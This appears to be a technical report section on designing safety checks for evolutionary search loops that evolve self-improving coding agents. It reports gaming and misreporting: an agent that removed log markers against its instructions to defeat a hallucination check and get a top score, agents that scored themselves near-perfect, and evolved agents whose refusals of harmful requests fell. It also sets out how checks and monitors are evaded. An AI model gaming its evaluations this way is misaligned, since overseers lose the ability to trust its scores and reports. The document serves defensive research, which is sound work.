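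where B is the range of possible scores. For ten rounds with one bit each, guaranteeing an error below a tenth of the range takes about 530 cases. For 200 rounds it takes about 7,100. With the three cases that each search used, the limit for ten rounds is larger than the whole range, so it guarantees nothing.

Keeping exploits out of the archive, so that they can't become parents, requires a check during the search. Each use of the check makes it weaker evidence about the final program. The builder therefore needs one set of test cases for deciding which programs enter the archive and another that the loop uses only once, at the end.

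Re-running only the winners uses far less computation than running every candidate twice. Oved and colleagues went through each search run in order and re-ran a program only when its score would beat the best valid score so far. This took about six re-runs per search run instead of 200. A search loop could do the same check before a new leader becomes a parent.

However, repeating the same evaluation repeats its mistakes. The data-transfer plans with false prices got the same prices when the researchers re-evaluated them. Only a comparison with the original network data revealed the errors. A re-run is useful when it measures something the first evaluation left out, such as the number of transactions scheduled.

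### Noise and safety margins

Some errors in φ are random, and selection favours candidates that benefit from them. If agents break a rule in 5% of their runs and the loop tests each agent 20 times, about 36% of them will pass every test and look perfectly compliant.

Evolutionary computation has methods for chance constraints, which need to hold only with a certain probability. *A Confidence-Driven Evolutionary Algorithm for Noisy Optimization with Joint Chance Constraints* (Halim, Singh and Ray, 2026) presents an algorithm that computes a 99% confidence interval for the probability that a candidate meets all its constraints. The candidate is classed as feasible if the whole interval lies above the required level, infeasible if the whole interval lies below it, and "maybe feasible" otherwise. Feasible candidates rank first and infeasible ones last. Once the search has found enough feasible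 candidates, it gives extra tests mainly to uncertain ones that might beat the current best.

In experiments on numerical problems, the method consistently met the required probability and scored competitively with four other algorithms. For agents, the number of tests can be a serious obstacle. Showing at this confidence level that an agent complies in at least 95% of runs requires 104 runs without a violation, and showing 99% requires 528.

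The method also makes each feasible label permanent, which a builder should change. A search that tests thousands of borderline candidates will label some infeasible ones feasible by luck, and their high scores will then keep them in the population. Retesting the leader without counting its old results would remove most of them.

Repeated tests don't help against an exploit, which passes every time.

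A safety margin deals with a different error, where a check tests only part of what the constraint covers. Georgiev and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve found loopholes when a condition had to hold everywhere but the verifier tested it only at separate points. Suppose a function must never fall below zero. If its slope is never steeper than 4 and the check tests points 0.01 apart, the function between two tested points can be at most 0.02 lower than at the nearer one. Requiring a value of at least 0.02 at every tested point therefore keeps the function from falling below zero anywhere.

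The margin also makes the check reject valid functions that come within 0.02 of zero, which may include the best one. A margin requires a graded φ and a known limit on how fast φ can change. It can't protect a rule such as "leave the tests alone", for the same reasons that ruled out safe optimisation for most programs.

### False rejections and correlated errors

Making a check stricter usually lowers β but also rejects more legitimate candidates. Suppose a check catches 95% of exploits and wrongly rejects 2% of legitimate programs. If 1% of 8,000 candidates are exploits, the check rejects 76 exploits and about 158 legitimate programs, so about two-thirds of its rejections are mistakes.

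Whether false rejections harm the search depends on how often they remove a program that matters. Pelleriti and colleagues found that on mathematical tasks the best program was typically six steps from the start. A given line of six programs has an 89% chance of passing every check if the false-rejection rate is 2%, and a 53% chance if it is 10%. These figures overstate the loss because the search may find another route, but several strict checks in a row could still slow it down considerably.

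Few studies measure false rejections. Vesper's paper gives no rate, but its inspecting agent flagged none of the roughly 380 programs that the weaker model wrote under inspection, which suggests that the agent wrongly rejects fewer than 1% of such programs. The stronger model's programs may have been harder to judge. In Gallego's study, two of the 16 programs that failed the held-out test were real improvements. They showed no gain on the held-out configuration because the hardware was already close to its limit there. A person can find such cases by reading the rejected programs that scored high, which are usually few enough to make this practical.

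Adding a second check lowers β without making the first one stricter, but the benefit depends on how often both miss the same exploit. If their miss rates are β₁ and β₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the chance that both miss it is

β₁β₂ + ρ·√(β₁(1 − β₁)·β₂(1 − β₂)).

If two checks each miss 5% of exploits, together they miss 0.25% when their misses are independent and about 1.4% when their misses have a correlation of 0.25. In a run of 8,000 candidates, each with probability p = 0.01 of being an exploit, that correlation raises the chance of accepting at least one exploit from 18% to 68%.

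An error correlation of 0.25 is realistic for language models. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports that value for pairs of models judging the same fixed claims. Both models in a pair accepted 13.3% of the false claims. Classifiers that read the models' internal activations reduced this to 9.1%, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as the models' errors.

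Choosing a better model as the second judge may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their capabilities improve. A different type of judge can share errors too. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a model built for judging.

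These studies used fixed material. In a search loop, invalid candidates survive when both judges miss them, so selection concentrates on the errors the judges share. A second check is more likely to fail independently if it uses different evidence. For example, a script that counts scheduled transactions doesn't read the code, so features of the code that mislead a judge don't affect the count.

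## A worked design for evolving a coding agent

A coding agent is a language model together with the prompts and tools it uses to read, edit and run code. In this design, the model stays fixed, and the agent rewrites its own prompts and tools to raise its score on a coding benchmark. The agent is therefore both the candidate and the mutation operator. If an agent breaks a rule, later candidates may copy the violation, and the agent also writes some of those candidates itself.

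### What happened in loops of this kind

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that starts from one simple coding agent. Each iteration picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few children. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark run, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code to produce a child. The archive admits every child that still runs and can still edit code. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real software repositories, up from 20% at the start. The researchers used sandboxes and time limits, kept the selection code fixed, and found no harmful or malicious behaviour.

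A separate run of 150 turns did produce an exploit. The run was meant to stop the agent's model from inventing tool calls by writing out a command and its supposed output without running anything. The agent's code put special markers in the log around each real tool call, and the evaluator detected invented calls by searching the model's own text for imitations of those markers. Agent 114 removed the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model then had nothing to imitate, so the evaluator found no invented calls and gave the agent the maximum score of 2.0. The highest score without the exploit was 1.67.

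Agent 114 lowered its measured violation by changing the record the check relied on. Zhang, Hu and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agents, because gaming was more frequent when agents could see them. They describe this one case but don't report how many agents in the archive gamed the check, so the rate of gaming can't be calculated from their account.

Safety can also decline without any gaming. Shao and colleagues, whose memory experiment found the fall in refusals from 99.4% to 54.4%, also ran a 20-iteration search over workflows, the sequences of model calls that an agent makes, using ordinary programming problems. Refusals of harmful coding requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, although the winning workflow looked harmless. It made three independent attempts and combined them, and the combining step tended to pick the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request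 was often the most harmful one.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, gave seven models a memory of how they had completed harmless tasks. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose for every model on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, it rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o reached 51% with the memories but only 38% with extra instructions of the same length. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the change, since they recorded how to finish tasks and included little about when to refuse.

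Training the model itself can also cause this decline. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* reports that refusal rates fell by about 25 percentage points over 500 steps of self-training. A loop that doesn't change the model's weights avoids this cause but not the others. According to *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026), it is still an open question whether a loop without human input can preserve a safety property from one generation to the next.

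### When an old pass stops being valid

A candidate that passes every check can become unsafe later if the rules around it change. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models speed up programs that verify permission before acting. A natural optimisation is to store the permission and reuse it until its version number changes. The researchers then added a rule that allowed permission to be revoked elsewhere without changing that number. The optimised programs kept acting after the revocation, while the starting program, which checked permission every time, remained correct.

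In 22 of 48 runs built from OpenEvolve and Darwin Gödel Machine components, an unsafe program stayed in first place through iteration 100. Each of those runs had a correct program in its archive, but the loop was still ranking programs by scores from before the rule changed. After the researchers rescored the archives under the new rule and continued the search, no run ended with a program that the original tests identified as unsafe, although independent tests identified three.

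Rejecting bad proposals didn't always help either, because when the program in use and both proposed replacements failed, the usual rule kept the failing program. The study also tried to recover from 42 failed programs. After six generations of editing the failed program, 14 cases were still unsafe, compared with one when the model edited the original starting program. Stronger models repaired more of the failures. In the main experiment, the search still cut the programs' running costs by more than 43% with full checking, not counting the cost of the checks.

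### A treatment for each requirement

The table assigns a treatment to each of the five requirements. The dollar limits are the ones used earlier.

| Requirement | Treatment | Reason | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave tests and logs untouched | Keep them out of reach; discard any agent that tries to change them | One change can invalidate the score or destroy evidence | The agent feeds the evaluator false material without touching a protected file |
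| Use only permitted addresses | Block other addresses; discard any agent that tries them | Blocking prevents the harm, but the agent may try again after release | Data leaves through a permitted address |
| Stay under $10 per problem | Penalty between $10 and $15; stop the run at $15 | A small overrun is harmless, and the builder can put a price on it | The agent saves money by skipping work that the benchmark doesn't test |
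| Report results truthfully | Software fills in the figures; discard the agent if its prose contains a false claim | The evaluator already has the true figures | Omissions, and claims that no check can test |
| Refuse harmful requests as often as the starting agent | Hard gate with a fixed margin | Known repairs recover only part of the loss | Harmful requests unlike those in the test |

Preventing tampering with the tests and logs takes two steps. First, the search loop must copy every file that defines the score before each edit and restore it afterwards, as the loop in *Harmony Harness* (2026) does. Second, a process outside the agent must write the logs. Agent 114 could not have removed the markers if the evaluator had recorded the tool calls itself.

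Discarding every agent that tries to reach a forbidden address will remove some innocent ones, such as one that tries to download an ordinary software package. The builder can avoid most of these losses by putting common packages in the sandbox before the run.

The cost penalty can use the earlier rate of half a point for each dollar over the $10 limit. An agent that scores 62% at $12 per problem then counts as 61 and outranks one that scores 60% at $9. The $12 agent can serve as a parent, but the final agent must cost $10 or less per problem.

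Stochastic ranking would be acceptable only for these cost overruns, which vary in size and are harmless to test. Even for them, the penalty is better because it depends on the size of the overrun.

The model repairs only edits that don't parse and agents that don't start. It doesn't try to repair a fall in refusals, because such repairs have worked poorly. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories only as references, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%. Adding a safety instruction to the evolved workflow raised the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

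The refusal gate should compare each candidate with the starting agent, not with its parent. If each child is allowed to refuse three percentage points less often than its parent, the refusal rate can fall 18 points over six generations without any candidate failing the check.

The gate is also more accurate with more test requests. Suppose the starting agent refuses 95% of harmful requests and the gate requires at least 92%. With 200 requests, the gate wrongly rejects about 2% of agents that are as cautious as the starting agent, and passes about 10% of agents whose true rate has fallen to 89%. With 1,000 requests, it rejects almost none of the first group and passes about 0.1% of the second. The test also needs harmless requests that sound dangerous, because an agent could otherwise pass by refusing too much. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues saw this over-refusal when they added examples of refusals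 to their agents' memories.

### One candidate, from proposal to archive

The order puts checks that run no code first and keeps the full benchmark until late.

1. The loop draws a parent that has passed every gate under the current version of the checks.
2. The parent edits a copy of its own prompts and tools in a sandbox. The only outside connection is to the language model.
3. Ordinary software rejects any change outside those files. If the new code doesn't parse or the agent doesn't start, the parent receives the error message and has at most two more attempts.
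4. The loop restores the protected files and computes a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anything in the candidate changes.
5. A reviewer model reads the edit, without code comments, and looks for attempts to exploit the evaluation. If it flags one, the loop discards the candidate without running it.
6. The candidate works on a few tasks in a sandbox that contains fake customer records. Programs outside the sandbox record its network requests, file changes and spending. Any attempt to reach a forbidden address or protected file ends the evaluation.
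7. The loop measures how often the candidate refuses harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.
8. The candidate runs on the full benchmark, and the meter stops any problem at $15.
9. A script counts the tests that ran and compares the agent's report with the outside records. A judge model checks a sample of the prose. If the candidate would take first place, the loop also runs it on fresh tasks.
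10. The loop confirms that the fingerprint still matches, then stores the candidate with its score, cost and parents.

The fingerprint in step 4 comes from *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026), which describes an agent that has rewritten its own code for 161 days while talking to the public. Reviewers approve one exact version of a change, and any later edit cancels the approval. The agent also can't use its ordinary tools to raise its spending limit.

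The design follows *Frontis-MA1* in reviewing the code before the run. Ishibashi and colleagues inspect candidates only after scoring, which is too late to prevent an unsafe evaluation. The reviewer in step 5 also has to read the agent's prompts, since they are part of the candidate, and a persuasive passage in a prompt could influence the reviewer's judgement.

In step 8, the grading tests should be added only after the agent finishes each task, as in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), so that the agent can't read or change them while it works.

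When the search ends, the builder freezes the chosen agent and tests it once on tasks the loop has never used. *Evo-Bench* (2026) follows this rule and returns no final-test results to the model that makes the edits. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) reports 123 rounds of self-improvement in which the optimiser found the evaluator's errors before it learned the task, and recommends the same kind of locked test.

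### What may appear in later prompts

Only two kinds of candidate may appear in a later prompt:

- the starting agent, as long as it passes the current checks;
- an archived agent that has passed every gate under the current checks and has no known violator among its ancestors or the examples in their prompts.

Agents that cost between $10 and $15 can still qualify, because a cost in that range brings a penalty rather than rejection. Agents don't see a rejected candidate's code, comments, plans or logs, except that a parent repairing an edit that failed to parse or start may see that edit.

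For other rejected candidates, the prompt can include only a sentence from a fixed list, such as "the last candidate tried to reach an address that is not permitted". The prompt should also leave out the checks' code, because agents gamed the checks more when they could see it.

### How many violations get through

Suppose the loop produces 2,000 candidates and 2% of them, or 40, break a requirement. If the check misses 10% of violations, it accepts about four of the 40. The table shows the effect of adding a second check with the same miss rate.

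| Checks | Expected false accepts | Chance of at least one |
|---|---:|---:|
| One check | 4 | 98% |
| Two checks with independent errors | 0.4 | 33% |
| Two checks, where the second misses half of what the first missed | 2 | 86% |

The last row corresponds to a correlation of 0.44 between the two checks' errors. If the correlation were 0.25, as measured for pairs of language models judging fixed claims, the expected number would be 1.3. Checks also miss the same problems in loops like this one. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that three differently prompted reviewers approved the same insecure coding habit, and that such habits remained in at least 28 of 30 outputs after further evolution on clean benchmarks.

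Step 9 therefore relies on counts and outside records instead of a second reading of the code. Even 0.4 expected false accepts is too many for a builder who can't tolerate any, so the design prevents tampering and forbidden requests where it can.

These figures count only violations that arise at the 2% rate. A false accept that becomes a parent can raise the rate among its children.

A builder also needs to measure the miss rate, and can do so by planting 50 agents with known violations and counting how many the check catches. If it catches 45, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 3% to 22%. The expected number of false accepts could then be from one to nine. It could be higher, because a search may find subtler violations than the builder planted.

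More checks also mean more false rejections. If two checks each wrongly reject 2% of compliant candidates, independently, the loop loses about 78 of the 1,960. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) reports a similar tradeoff in self-evolving agents, where safeguards cut the share of harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2% but raised the share of missed improvements from zero to 16.5%. Missing that many improvements is reasonable to prevent a leaked database, but not to prevent a small cost overrun.

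### What to log

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the initial agent, task order, update history, evaluator version, and both accepted and rejected candidates. *Frontis-MA1* also stores a card for each program with its parents, score, error type, running time and token use. This loop also needs a list of every program that appeared in the prompt, because a candidate can copy a method from an example that was not its parent.

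Four figures from these records would show trouble early.

| Figure | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|
| Share of candidates that break a requirement, by generation | Ten or more in a batch of 200, where the expected number is four, or none in two batches in a row |
| Repairs per accepted candidate | A steady rise |
| Descendants of candidates flagged late | More descendants for each new flag, which means the loop is finding violations too slowly |
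| Gap between the loop's check and a held-out check | Archived agents that fail the held-out check |

If the violation rate stayed at 2%, a batch would have ten or more violations by chance less than 1% of the time. Two batches with none would be even rarer, and could mean that a candidate has found a way to stop the check from detecting violations, as agent 114 did. Running the planted violators again would distinguish this from a real improvement.

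The gap between search scores and held-out results deserves the most attention. In *Beyond Endpoint Performance*, the validation used to select updates agreed with results on unseen episodes only about 56% of the time. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* describes experiments in which agents gave themselves nearly perfect scores while their performance on sealed tests stayed low or fell. Held-out cases become less reliable with repeated use, so the builder should replace them during the run.

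The refusal test has to cover every candidate, even though *ANCHOR* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found diminishing returns from more frequent supervision of self-evolving agents. In one of Shao and colleagues' experiments, a customer-service agent's safety held steady for about 50 rounds, then collapsed after the agent received a high rating for an unjustified refund. A periodic test could miss such a drop until the agent already had descendants.

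### Removing a tainted lineage

Suppose an audit finds that candidate 300 tampered with its tests, and that it already has 60 descendants. The loop should stop drawing parents, then quarantine candidate 300, its descendants, and every candidate written with any of them in the prompt. It should also remove summaries that describe the quarantined programs. The builder then fixes the check and reruns it on the whole archive, because an unrelated candidate may use the same trick.

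Candidate 300 should be removed along with its descendants. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that later agents inherit tampered components, so the damage can accumulate. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026), removing the flawed source and everything derived from it worked better than removing the source alone. Rollback still did not recover all the lost performance, which supports strict checks before admission.

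Some of the 60 descendants may not carry the violation. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that similar failures in several descendants don't prove that they inherited the failure, and that tracing how they came to have it requires records of origin and independent tests. The builder could therefore retest each descendant and readmit those that pass. If half of them carry the violation and the corrected check misses 10% of those, retesting would readmit three violators. The number could be higher, because these agents descend from one that had already passed the loop's checks.

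For tampering, forbidden network requests, false reports and lost refusals, the safer rule is to discard all 60 descendants, even though perhaps 30 of them are sound. But if a cost violation came from a faulty meter, the builder can correct the meter, measure the descendants again and keep them.

A good feature doesn't have to disappear with the lineage. A person can describe it in a sentence, and a clean agent can rebuild it from that description and go through every check. A model should not write the description, because in experiments by Hu and colleagues, plans written by cheating models led other models to cheat.

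The search should resume from the nearest ancestor that is outside the quarantine and passes the current checks. The recovery experiment by Zhang, Wang and colleagues supports starting from clean code, although it tested only a return to the original program. If the builder has already released an agent from the tainted lineage, a passing ancestor should replace it without waiting for the loop to produce a repair. If no ancestor passes, the released agent should stop running until one does.
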